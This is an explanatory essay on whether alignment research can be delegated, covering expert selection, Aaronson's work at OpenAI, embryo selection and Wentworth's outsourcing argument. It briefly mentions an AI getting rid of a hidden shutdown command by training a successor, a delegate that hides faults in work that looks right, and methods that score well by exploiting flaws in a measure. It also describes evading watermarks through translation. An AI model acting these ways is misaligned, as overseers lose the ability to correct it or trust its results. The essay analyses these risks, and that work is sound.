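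When readers asked why he had not challenged others to write a list, Yudkowsky replied that he did not really believe in such tests. He expected to fail many that other people might build around things they found easy. He set one anyway, in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. Corrigibility is the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Yudkowsky was writing design principles for it as part of an online novel, about 2,200 words in an afternoon. He invited readers to write better ones before he published his a day or so later.

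Several did try. One reader posted 15 principles after about 40 minutes, and another spent one and a half to three hours on a longer list. Someone replied that the 15 principles were the best attempt so far. Someone else then pointed out a danger in the third principle, which describes an AI whose final goal is not to exist. Such an AI might destroy a great deal besides itself to make sure nobody could rebuild it. Another writer later spent about three hours expanding an entry by the researcher Jan Kulveit into *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*.

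The exercise showed that other people could quickly produce such ideas and find faults in them when asked, but it could not show whether they would have done so unasked. Christiano had predicted that the outcome would depend on taste, since people would disagree about what made an idea interesting.

The same difficulty came up under the original list. A researcher named five further problems off the top of his head, and Yudkowsky urged him to expand them into a post but said his own list was meant to cover more central ones. That may well be true, but if Yudkowsky alone decides which problems are central, no list by anyone else can count as evidence against him.

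A fairer test could be based on his own statement that the insight lies in finding flaws. Researchers would collect alignment proposals with serious flaws that nobody has published, then see whether training helps people find those flaws. Each account of the insight predicts a different result.

| If the insight is | Training that should help | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Working for months beside someone who has it | People who only read do as well as the apprentices |
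| A habit of noticing flaws | Practice on flawed proposals, with feedback | People who practise do no better on new proposals |
| Rare talent | None, so the only remedy is to search for it | People chosen at random improve a great deal |

Such a test could be small. Suppose 15 trained and 15 untrained people look for the same flaw, and nine of the trained people find it but only three of the untrained people do. If training made no difference, a random split of the 30 people would produce a gap this large in the trained group's favour only about 3% of the time. The hard part would be finding flaws that experts agree are real and that resemble the ones that would matter in a superintelligence.

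### Attempts to teach it

Yudkowsky's essays from the late 2000s were one attempt to teach this insight. He hoped that a younger reader would overtake him, and *The final book of rationality* (2018) credits him with specific efforts to bring this about. In 2022 he said that the attempt had not worked.

That result is hard to interpret. The essays may have taught the wrong things, or the people who could have learned from them may never have read them. Yudkowsky also judged the results of his own teaching, and Christiano would have judged them differently. The attempt is some evidence that essays alone are not enough, but little evidence about whether apprenticeship or practice would work.

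The organisers of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar tried a more intensive approach in 2026, bringing 30 people to a château near Prague for a month. *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* described the aim as giving promising newcomers a deep understanding of some large pieces of the problem. The organisers think that researchers still cannot state the core problems satisfactorily, and that most training programmes push newcomers towards smaller problems that yield a paper within months.

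*AFFINE a retrospective* reports that good mentors were scarce, so the participants mostly taught each other, using an app where they could offer to explain a topic. Mentors gave talks and individual advice. The organisers think having to teach an idea is one of the best ways to make someone rethink it, and they came to value unscheduled time around a whiteboard most.

The main obstacle was the participants' wish to produce something. The organisers told them that nobody would judge them on output, but the participants did not believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. According to one participant, the organisers called a compulsory meeting halfway through the month to tell everyone to stop concentrating on visible results. The organisers write that they eventually succeeded by saying plainly that they wanted ambitious theoretical work on which nobody could make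 much headway in a month.

They believe they got the participants to think freely about the whole problem, but say they cannot measure this. Their figures come from the participants, whose ratings on a scale of one to ten averaged 9.1 for recommending the seminar and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. These ratings show that people valued the month, but not that anyone became better at finding flaws, since someone who came away confident in a mistaken idea might give the same scores.

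Participants' later success would also be hard to interpret. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, the seminar's funding proposal, requested at least $179,520, or about $6,000 for each of the 30 people who eventually came. With more money, the organisers planned to support about ten of the most promising participants for a year. If those ten then did excellent work, the seminar might have taught them the insight or selected people who already had it. To tell which, the organisers would need to compare them with similar applicants who did not attend.

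### What the principal can pass on

If nobody can teach the insight, the delegate must find it alone. The principal can contribute little beyond the question, because they cannot explain what makes the problem hard or warn the delegate about the mistakes that matter most.

This would be a bigger problem for AI delegates than for human ones, who could at least work beside the people who seem to have the insight. An AI system learns much of what it knows from text, and Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that words only trace people's real thoughts, so a system that imitates the words misses most of the thinking underneath. Christiano found this fairly plausible but not at all obvious, and thought that progress in language models was evidence against it.

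AI developers can also get around the problem by rewarding a model for good results instead of showing it how to get them. The model can then acquire abilities that nobody knows how to describe. Nobody could have told Claude how to prove the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, because nobody knew how. But Alpöge could still steer the search, and the two of them had an exact question and a mechanical check on the answer. In conceptual alignment research, the principal has neither an exact question nor a mechanical check, so being unable to teach the delegate is a much bigger problem.

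The organisers of AFFINE expect this to limit what AI can do for alignment. They think the problem will by default be handed to AI systems, and that these systems will be much better at solving well-specified problems than at deciding what the problem is. Progress would then depend on how many people understand the problem, which is a reason to keep training them even if the seminar's results are uncertain.

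A principal with a partial understanding can still give the delegate a list of known flaws, which would save it from rediscovering them. Yudkowsky's list could serve this purpose even if he is right that reading it does not make anyone his peer. A delegate that found and fixed the list's mistakes would have shown the ability he was looking for, even if it could not have written the list.

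## Finding or producing a more capable human researcher

If nobody can teach the ability that alignment research needs, a principal can look for a person who has it or try to produce one. Looking is cheaper and quicker, but the principal must be able to recognise the right person.

### Choosing someone better than oneself

*Above-Average AI Scientists* includes an example of how this can go wrong. At an early conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, Yudkowsky had lunch with the head of a project funded by a major corporation. The man had better academic credentials and many more years of experience than Yudkowsky, but he turned out to be a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that people could start such a project without passing any test.

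He believed he could tell leading AI researchers such as John McCarthy from weaker ones by the way they wrote on their websites. He admitted this works only for readers who are capable enough themselves. Someone who finds every professor impressive will see no difference, and someone who overrates their own judgement may see differences that are not there.

Waiting for volunteers may not help either. Yudkowsky thought that in 2008 most people drawn to the goal of human-level AI did not realise how hard it was, while the most capable researchers knew their limits and worked on something else.

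In *Great Hackers*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2004) describes the same difficulty in companies, which he calls the design paradox. Managers without taste who want to hire a great designer to make beautiful products cannot recognise one from a portfolio. Awards and previous jobs are little help, because in Graham's view they depend more on fashion and connections than on ability. He similarly tells people who cannot program but want to manage programmers to "give up".

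Even good programmers find it hard to judge each other at first. When Graham met Trevor Blackwell, whom he now considers a great programmer, he thought Blackwell was an idiot. He thinks the only way to judge a programmer is to work with them. Mathematicians are easier to judge, he says, because they broadly agree on which problems are hard and what makes a good solution. An outsider looking for a great mathematician can ask other mathematicians. Alignment researchers agree less, so a principal who asks several of them may get different answers.

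### What a novice can go by

The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful than Graham. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. The novice can consider how well each one argues, how many other experts agree with each, how people who assess experts rate the two, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

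A novice usually can't check an expert's premises but can follow a debate between two experts. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick and smooth answers may only reflect practice at debating. A newcomer to alignment can see that Christiano answered many of the points in *AGI Ruin*, but needs to know the subject to tell whether his answers were right.

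Counting experts works only if they reach their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H. The novice should then multiply the odds that H is true by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).

If expert Y agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again, by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

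Suppose each expert believes a true hypothesis 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. One expert's belief then multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by 4, and the beliefs of two independent experts multiply them by 16. But if expert Y believes whatever expert X believes, Y will agree with X whether or not the hypothesis is true, so Y's agreement adds no evidence, and neither would the agreement of a thousand such followers.

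In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that it is often a bad idea to decide by how many experts are on each side, but denies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions holds in general. One plausible exception is a group of followers who chose their guru carefully, since their choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. Still, alignment is a small field where many people learned the subject from the same few writers, so ten researchers who agree may provide much less evidence than ten independent opinions would.

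Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman points out that they depend on the people who award them agreeing about a field's methods and basic facts. A principal can infer from a physics doctorate that other physicists found the holder competent, but conceptual alignment research has few agreed methods to certify people in.

Interests are easier to discover, because a principal can usually find out who employs an alignment researcher. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. But ruling out every alignment researcher with an interest would leave few candidates, since some work for companies that sell AI and others for organisations that raise money by warning about it.

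Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Most people cannot work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether one occurs. An astronomer who consistently predicts eclipses correctly earns the trust of people who could never do the calculation.

Alignment researchers can build this sort of record by making predictions about current models, which is why Christiano's offer to make competing predictions was useful. But by the time anyone can check their claims about superintelligence, it may be too late to choose another expert. Researchers also disagree about how much they can infer about later models from success with current ones.

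Some philosophers have replied to Goldman that a novice needs expertise to properly use the evidence he describes. This seems right for arguments and credentials, but less so for predictions a novice can check, such as those of eclipses. A principal who wants to choose a good delegate for alignment research will therefore probably have to learn a fair amount about alignment first.

### Paying eminent people to work on alignment

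One way to avoid judging ability is to hire people whose ability nobody doubts. In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) suggests a fellowship for people such as the mathematician Terence Tao and the champion programmer Gennady Korotkevich. Each would get about $5 million for a year's work, whatever the results. They would start with a two-week retreat, and leading alignment researchers would guide them. Those researchers could also choose whom to invite by naming their dream team.

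Colbourn thinks newcomers could catch up quickly because the field is so young. He also thinks a lone genius could achieve more in alignment than in, say, climate change. Someone who discovers a new source of energy needs many other people to build it around the world, whereas a small group could accept a proof about alignment and use it in the first system that needs it. This argument depends on the solution being a proof, or something equally easy to hand over.

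He lists several risks himself. Recruits might end up making AI more capable instead of safer. Prizewinners tend to be older and may find it harder to think in a new way. Success in one field also may not carry over to another. Michael Jordan, for example, was the best basketball player of his time but never became a top baseball player.

Yudkowsky had already objected to such plans in *AGI Ruin*. He doubted that people with obvious achievements in fields where they quickly find out whether a result is good would do equally well without this feedback. He added that they had chosen fields where their talent would be easy to see, which might not be where humanity most needed it. He also thought they would probably lack the special ability that alignment requires, simply because it is rare. In his view, they would not know where the real difficulties were, and neither they nor their funders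 could tell good work from bad.

The point about feedback is convincing for conceptual research. Mathematicians usually discover a mistake when a proof fails, and part of a great mathematician's skill may be in using such failures. The point about choosing a field is weaker, since many mathematicians chose theirs as students, before they had heard of alignment.

People who can make major contributions are rare, so most recruits would probably fail, but the plan may still be worthwhile. If each recruit had an independent 2% chance of making a major contribution, funding 50 of them for a total of $250 million would give a 64% chance of at least one. Nobody knows whether 2% is realistic, and the money would achieve little unless someone recognised the contribution.

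Yudkowsky preferred to promise anyone who did good work a large payment afterwards, and to decide separately whom to support in advance. Such a prize would spare the funder from picking the right person, but somebody would still have to judge the work.

It is also unclear whether eminent people would agree to work on alignment. Yudkowsky said he would gladly pay Tao, but that his advisers always told him nobody can pay people of that level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that paying university professors had not worked particularly well. Others replied that it was worth asking Tao himself, and that von Neumann had sometimes done contract work for extraordinary sums. Hassabis says he has talked to Tao about the subject.

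Colbourn found mixed evidence from industry. The technology company Huawei recruited four Fields medallists, but they kept working on topics close to their earlier research. The hedge fund Renaissance Technologies persuaded leading mathematicians to leave academia. Colbourn suggests that people who don't want money for themselves could use it to fund scholarships or found an institute. Graham says that great programmers like the idea of a fortune mainly because it would let them work on whatever they want. If mathematicians feel the same, a recruit might do the year's work and then use the money to return to number theory.

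Colbourn approached people and organisations who could have started the fellowship, but none of them took it on. By the time he published the proposal in March 2023, he thought stopping the development of more general AI was more urgent.

AI has since weakened part of Colbourn's case for hiring medallists. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026 suggests that an AI system could supply much of the mathematical ability he wanted them for. A human recruit might now be more useful for choosing the right questions, and having solved a famous problem is weaker evidence of that skill than of mathematical ability.

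### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Scott Aaronson, an eminent theorist, did move to alignment after about 20 years on the theory of quantum computing. In *OpenAI!*, a post from June 2022, he recalls readers of his blog asking what would persuade him to work on alignment. He replied that money was not the main consideration. He wanted a technical question that he might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle, since his whole career had consisted of getting hooked on one puzzle after another. Leike, then at OpenAI, saw the exchange and asked whether Aaronson was serious.

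OpenAI let him work mostly from Texas and spend 30% of his time on his quantum computing group. He planned to stay for one year but stayed for two. His task was to find out what computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve, could contribute to making AI do what people want.

His recruiters were especially interested in theorems about a weak verifier who questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover. The most famous is IP = PSPACE, from 1990. In an interview with Filan (2023), Aaronson illustrated it with an alien who plays perfect chess. If White can always force a win, the alien could convince people of this in a short conversation, even if they did not trust it and could do only small calculations themselves.

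The method turns logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. The whole claim about chess then becomes a statement about polynomials, which the verifier can test with random numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of degree *d* in one variable agree at no more than *d* points, so an alien that lied about a polynomial would almost certainly fail a test at a random point.

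Aaronson couldn't turn this into more than an analogy for alignment. "White has a win in chess" is a mathematical statement, but nobody knows how to write "this AI loves humanity" as one. In their weekly calls, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, would listen to Aaronson report on his other work, encourage him, and then ask for the complexity-theoretic definition of goodness. Aaronson never had much progress to report. His *Theory and AI Alignment*, written in late 2025, suggests that formalising a statement like "this AI loves humanity" may be 90% of the problem. OpenAI had brought in an expert at solving precisely defined problems and found that it first needed someone to define this one.

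He had also hoped to help with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. But most progress there came from experiments, and he thought OpenAI's engineers could do any experimental work better than he could.

He got further when he asked how people would misuse language models, for example by handing in essays that a model had written. His answer was a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token, and the program normally picks one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key gives each candidate a number *r* between 0 and 1, which depends on that candidate and the few tokens before it. The program then picks the token with the largest value of

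*r*^(1/*p*).

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the key gives them the numbers 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7. The formula gives 0.36, 0.48 and 0.17, so the program picks the second token.

Without the key, the values of *r* look random, and the scheme still picks each token with its original probability. If *r* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance that *r*^(1/*p*) falls below *x* is *x*^*p*. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − *p*, so the chance that they all fall below *x* is *x*^(1−*p*). The chance that a given token wins is therefore

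∫₀¹ *p x*^(*p*−1) · *x*^(1−*p*) d*x* = *p*.

The watermark therefore doesn't make the writing worse. Anyone with the key can work out *r* for every token in a text and add up ln(1/(1 − *r*)). These terms average 1 in ordinary text and more than 1 in watermarked text, because the scheme favours tokens with a high *r*.

Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed for a verdict grows in proportion to

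(1/*δ*²) log(1/*α*),

where *δ* is the average entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, and *α* is the acceptable chance of a mistake. Halving the entropy makes the necessary text four times as long. A list of the first 200 prime numbers leaves the model almost no choice of tokens, so it can hardly carry a watermark at all.

An OpenAI engineer built a working prototype, but the company never released it, partly for fear that customers would switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind uses a very similar method in Gemini. Anyone can evade Aaronson's watermark by having a model write in French and then translating the result. Aaronson also mentions a paper co-written by his colleague Boaz Barak that describes a general class of attacks on such watermarks.

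He also suggested giving an AI a secret shutdown command, hidden so well that the AI could not find it by examining its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. He drew on a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues about hiding such commands in certain models, though other researchers later found technical problems in the paper. Even if nobody could find the command, the AI might be able to get rid of it by training a successor that lacked it, although the AI would then have to align that successor.

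Aaronson's time at OpenAI ended in 2024, when Leike and Sutskever resigned and the company split up the team. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he calls his 15 years of mostly avoiding alignment a huge mistake. He has since set up a group in Texas to apply theoretical computer science to alignment. The group is looking for problems as well as people, because requests to formalise something are common but exact conjectures to prove or disprove are much rarer. In late 2025 he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do for alignment, only a collection of cases where they had helped or might help.

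Aaronson's case is evidence that eminent people can be persuaded to change fields. OpenAI persuaded him with interesting problems and convenient terms, and he produced a sound piece of work. He did not solve the central problem or expect to, because he believes that scientists need a clear mathematical theory or data to find out when they are wrong. He therefore looked for parts of alignment that offered one or the other. One would expect this from Yudkowsky's point about feedback, but good scientists also approach most hard problems this way.

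Aaronson's case is only weak evidence about recruiting in general. He was not a typical newcomer, because he had followed debates about AI risk since about 2006 and had taught Christiano at MIT. He also worked remotely, kept up his quantum research and had only two years. Even if one in ten such recruits would solve something fundamental, a single hire would fail nine times out of ten. Nobody knows what another theorist would have done in his place, or what OpenAI would have gained by hiring more engineers instead.

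### Raising human intelligence

Yudkowsky would rather produce more capable people than search for them. In 2023 he said that making people smarter has a chance of going right, while making an extremely smart AI has no realistic chance at present. Enhancement starts with minds that are already very similar to ours, and many people already have the kindness one would want in a powerful delegate. He doesn't think an AI gets human values by learning from human text, because it learns to imitate everyone who wrote the text without becoming like them, much as an actor can play a character without becoming that person.

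Embryo selection is the method closest to practice. Parents using in vitro fertilisation have several embryos tested, and a predictor estimates each one's future intelligence by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

Published estimates of the benefit differ widely. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by an average of 11.5 points. Ehud Karavani and co-authors (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put the gain at about 2.5 points with the technology of the time. Most of the difference comes from the quality of the predictor. The average gain is roughly

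*E* × 15 × *r* / √2.

Here *E* is how many standard deviations above the embryos' average the best one is expected to be, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in points. *r* is the correlation between the prediction and IQ, and the √2 accounts for siblings being more genetically alike than strangers. The predictor that Karavani and co-authors considered explained about 5% of the variation in IQ. Shulman and Bostrom's figure fits a future predictor that explains 50%.

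| Variation in IQ explained | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points | 5.9 points |
| 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

A better predictor therefore helps more than a few extra embryos. Predictors have improved since 2019. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the American company Heliospect Genomics was promising more than six IQ points from a choice of ten embryos, which would require a predictor that explains about 14% of the variation. By 2025 the companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were also selling predictions of embryos' intelligence. The real gain may be smaller, because predictors tend to be less accurate at telling siblings apart than at telling strangers apart. The first child known to have been born after this type of screening, which her parents used to reduce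 the risk of disease, turned six in 2026, so nobody can yet compare the predictions with how selected children do as adults.

Gains of this size would rarely produce someone as able as von Neumann. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in a million scores at least 71 points above average. Raising a group's average by 2.5 points would make such people a little over twice as common, and raising it by 11.5 points would make them about 34 times as common. Among 10,000 children of average parents, the expected number would still be only about 0.02 with the smaller gain and 0.3 with the larger. More able parents would improve the odds, but IQ is an uncertain guide to scientific ability at these extremes.

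Larger gains would need several rounds of selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them and select again, without waiting for the embryos to grow into adults. Shulman and Bostrom thought five rounds might add up to 65 IQ points. Nobody can yet do this safely with human cells. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University made eggs from human skin cells and fertilised them, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected to need at least another decade before trying the technique in patients.

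The resulting children would need time to grow up. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2048, and AI companies expect their systems to do much of their research long before that. Yudkowsky himself doubts that genetically engineered people would arrive in time. He has suggested quicker methods, such as using brain scanners to train adults to notice when they are rationalising, but he called these a last resort, and there is no evidence that they would produce anyone like von Neumann. Enhancement could therefore plausibly help during a long pause in AI development, but it would be a poor substitute for the pause.

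Another objection is that enhanced people might have bad values. Brilliant people have made alarming proposals despite having human values. Von Neumann, for example, argued for a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Selecting for one trait can also change others. Yudkowsky compares this to animal breeding, and he expects that people bred to be nicer than anyone has ever been would turn out strange in other ways.

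A single round of selection carries little risk of this kind, because it picks a child the parents might have had anyway. Many rounds could produce people unlike anyone who has lived before, so experience with ordinary people would be less reassuring. Still, an enhanced person would probably be easier to understand than an AI, could not make thousands of copies of themselves, and would spend 20 years growing up among people who could get to know them.

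They could also turn the job down. Someone with von Neumann's talent might prefer physics or want to build more capable AI, and the principal would again have to offer something besides money.

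## Stating the problem, and asking the delegate what we should want

A principal who has found a capable and willing delegate still has to say what the delegate should do. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that the principal (his "client") will usually understand the problem too poorly to delegate it. He expects this to be the main bottleneck, and thinks making the AI a better expert will do little to fix it.

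### Seven perpendicular lines

Wentworth starts from a comedy sketch, *The Expert*. A client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that the job is possible in principle.

Anyone who knows a little geometry can see why it is not. On a flat sheet, two lines that are both perpendicular to a third are parallel, so at most two lines can be mutually perpendicular. Ordinary space allows three, like the edges that meet in the corner of a room, and a space of *n* dimensions allows *n*, so seven lines would need seven dimensions. The client doesn't know this, so the expert's objection sounds like an excuse to them.

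Such a job can turn out in several ways. At best, the expert knows what the client really needs and ignores the parts of the request that make no sense. A less scrupulous expert hands over something that looks right and hides its faults. The client and the expert may each believe they have understood the other when neither has, or a well-meaning expert may guess wrong about what the client wants.

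Wentworth thinks the sketch is too optimistic, because the client in it has already hired a real expert. A client this ignorant could easily have hired someone equally ignorant, which is the difficulty Graham described with designers. With an AI system, the equivalent of hiring is choosing which behaviour to train or prompt. People who rate a model's answers about alignment cannot reliably reward expert thinking if they cannot tell it from confident nonsense.

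In his example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question, and is not trying to deceive anyone. Their boss is relieved and trusts the answer, although the model's prediction had nothing to do with whether people would be happy.

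Wentworth had GPT-3 in mind, and his example is dated because companies now train models to answer questions, not just to continue text. He thought that at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment would spot this mistake, and that mistakes in practice would be subtler. But a boss could make the same kind of mistake today, by ruling out one way for an answer to be wrong and concluding that it must be right.

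Nobody in the example notices that anything has gone wrong. Engineers often improve a product by watching it fail and fixing the cause, but they can only fix failures they know about. Wentworth concludes that trial and error cannot solve the problem.

A better interface might help a little. Wentworth describes an aircraft that had identical levers side by side for the flaps and the landing gear, so pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land. Putting a small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem. An interface for an AI system could similarly remind people that the model's words may not match reality, but its designer would first have to know which mistakes people are likely to make.

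He recommends that the client become partly expert by studying how to align AI much smarter than people, including the parts they hope to hand over, since those are where they will need to ask good questions. He argues that even incomplete knowledge is useful, because a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would have been more likely to catch the mistake.

### Outsourcing in ordinary life

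Some readers replied that this argument proves too much, because it would also rule out most white-collar jobs, which consist of thinking that somebody else has outsourced. Nobody could design an iPhone or an airliner alone, yet companies sell both.

Wentworth answered that in most successful outsourcing, the client could have done the work, mainly wants to keep up appearances, or is buying something standardised, such as a simple will. Patients are easy to fool, for example, but other doctors have some idea of which treatments should work. As an example of custom work, he said that his uncle, who is in the septic business, had hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers, and that the app was a mess.

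The uncle noticed that his app was slow and full of bugs, but he could not tell in advance which developers were competent, and he could not afford one app after another until he found a good developer. A richer client might have found one by trial and error, so the case supports Wentworth's point about hiring better than his point about unnoticed failure.

Another reader argued that people who know nothing about a job can still outsource it if they can easily see whether it has succeeded. Without knowing how to design a rocket, President Kennedy could have offered $500 million to any American organisation that landed astronauts on the Moon. Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, could not have bought a vaccine this way, because nobody had a standard method of testing whether a treatment worked. The reader agreed with Wentworth that alignment is currently more like Louis XV's problem.

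A different objection is that people who are too ignorant to delegate alignment research are also too ignorant to do it. If they cannot recognise a good idea from an AI, they won't recognise one of their own, so Wentworth has given no reason to prefer human research. He answered that people learn about the problem by working on it, and then become better at delegating parts of it.

Someone who hoped to automate alignment research agreed that people should work on it themselves now, partly for this reason. They thought that if today's researchers would succeed given much more time, those researchers would also have a reasonable chance with help from many AI systems of roughly human ability. This kind of delegation already includes Wentworth's remedy. People still disagree about how much the principal has to learn first and whether there is time.

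A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay suggested training the AI to explain its answers as usefully as possible, so that the client learns along the way. But the reviewer cautioned that people who do not understand alignment cannot test whether an AI that explains other subjects well also explains alignment well. The reviewer also worried that a reckless company might ask its own AI for advice and get back a reckless plan.

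### Who designs the measure

The automated researchers of 2026 all worked towards a score. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) treats choosing such a score as conceptual research. His other two types are empirical research, which he compares to science, and direct alignment work, which he compares to engineering. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

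Researchers normally design their measures during empirical work, and this is often the hardest part. Cotton-Barratt counts it as conceptual because AI agents could take over the rest of an experiment without taking over this part. Running alignment experiments takes much the same skills as making AI more capable, which companies are automating anyway. Agents may therefore be able to do a lot of empirical research before they are any good at conceptual research, which makes it more important for people to work out what the agents should measure.

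The simple model behind embryo selection also shows how much depends on the measure. Suppose agents try many training methods and keep the one with the highest score. If scores and true alignment both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, the average improvement in true alignment is

*E* × *r*

standard deviations, where *E* is again how far the best score is expected to lie above the average.

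| Correlation between score and true alignment | Best of 100 methods | Best of 10,000 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Tripling the correlation helps far more than running a hundred times as many experiments. The model also overstates the value of a poor measure, because it assumes that the correlation holds even for the highest scores, when in practice a method may score highest by exploiting a flaw in the measure. Cotton-Barratt warns that optimising for the best available measures could produce worse results than following researchers' best guesses about how to train a system.

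David Demitri Africa, who has tried to forecast which parts of alignment research AI can take over, thinks AI can already help design the measures by suggesting ways to formalise a concern. People still have to judge whether a formal version captures the right concern, and he does not expect this to change within 18 months. OpenAI needed this sort of judgement when it asked Aaronson for a definition of goodness.

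Carlsmith offers some comfort by arguing that companies will try hard to solve this problem, because difficulty evaluating work also slows the automation of capabilities research and much else they would pay for. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue or chip production, but people can measure alignment only by their own fallible judgement.

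Cotton-Barratt thinks that anyone who could automate conceptual research well would be "approximately done" with alignment, because the resulting systems could prepare the other two types of work for automation and tell people how far to trust the methods. If so, a principal can safely delegate stating the problem only once most of it is solved.

### Asking what people would want

Perhaps the delegate could work out what the principal wants. Noahpinion's *Your future job will be to keep AI on task* (2026) argues that people will always have a comparative advantage in knowing what they want. But people often ask for things they later regret, and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) collects evidence from philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and hard to specify. It recommends starting from ideal preference theories, which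 define what is good for people as what they would want under better conditions, such as if they knew more.

Yudkowsky had proposed a goal of this kind for a Friendly AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his volition, box B, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

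Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses three terms for the ways this can go wrong:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. A person's future wishes may depend on chance or on choices that nobody can foresee.
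- **Muddle** is inconsistency. Someone might not want a banana if they had one, and complain if they didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a much wiser Fred incomprehensible.

At first, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require more agreement for bringing something about than for preventing it. For example, suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. That may be a good reason to stop someone from destroying all the cheesecake, but not to fill everyone's life with it. While writing the paper, he decided that such rules might make early mistakes too hard to correct, and that perhaps they did not belong in the first version of the AI. He still wanted the AI to stop safely instead of guessing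 if it could not make sense of humanity's wishes.

Coherent extrapolated volition covers only part of the alignment problem, because it describes what an AI should do but not how to build an AI that does it. Yudkowsky thought the harder part was designing a goal system that would not wipe out humanity by mistake. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

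It was also only meant as a starting point. Once the AI had a rough idea of what humanity wanted, humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace the whole scheme with something better. The programmers would not have to be right about everything. But "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," as Yudkowsky puts it, so their first version would have to be good enough to answer very complicated questions.

Cotton-Barratt describes a more recent version of this hope. An AI that already cared about being aligned, and was honest with itself, could reflect on each change to itself and gradually become more aligned, whatever "aligned" turns out to mean. The AI's values would not need to be perfect at the start, but people would find it hard to be confident that they were close enough.

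### Leaving philosophy to more competent successors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. The online reference entry *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that people should not choose a superintelligence's values directly, because they are probably wrong about ethics. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, and earlier societies accepted practices, such as slavery, that now seem terrible. People today probably have serious moral blind spots too, and an AI with fixed values could make these permanent. A superintelligence would be more likely than its makers to be right, so Bostrom thinks they should defer to it where they can.

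Bostrom also argues that a discovery is valuable because people have it earlier than they otherwise would. If more competent successors could easily answer an old philosophical question, a philosopher who answers it today has only brought the answer forward. But the work of making sure that those successors exist and are competent can't be left to them, so Bostrom suggests doing that first and postponing some of the eternal questions. Christiano had argued similarly in 2012 that while catastrophe threatens, people should concentrate on survival and leave what philosophy they can to someone with more time.

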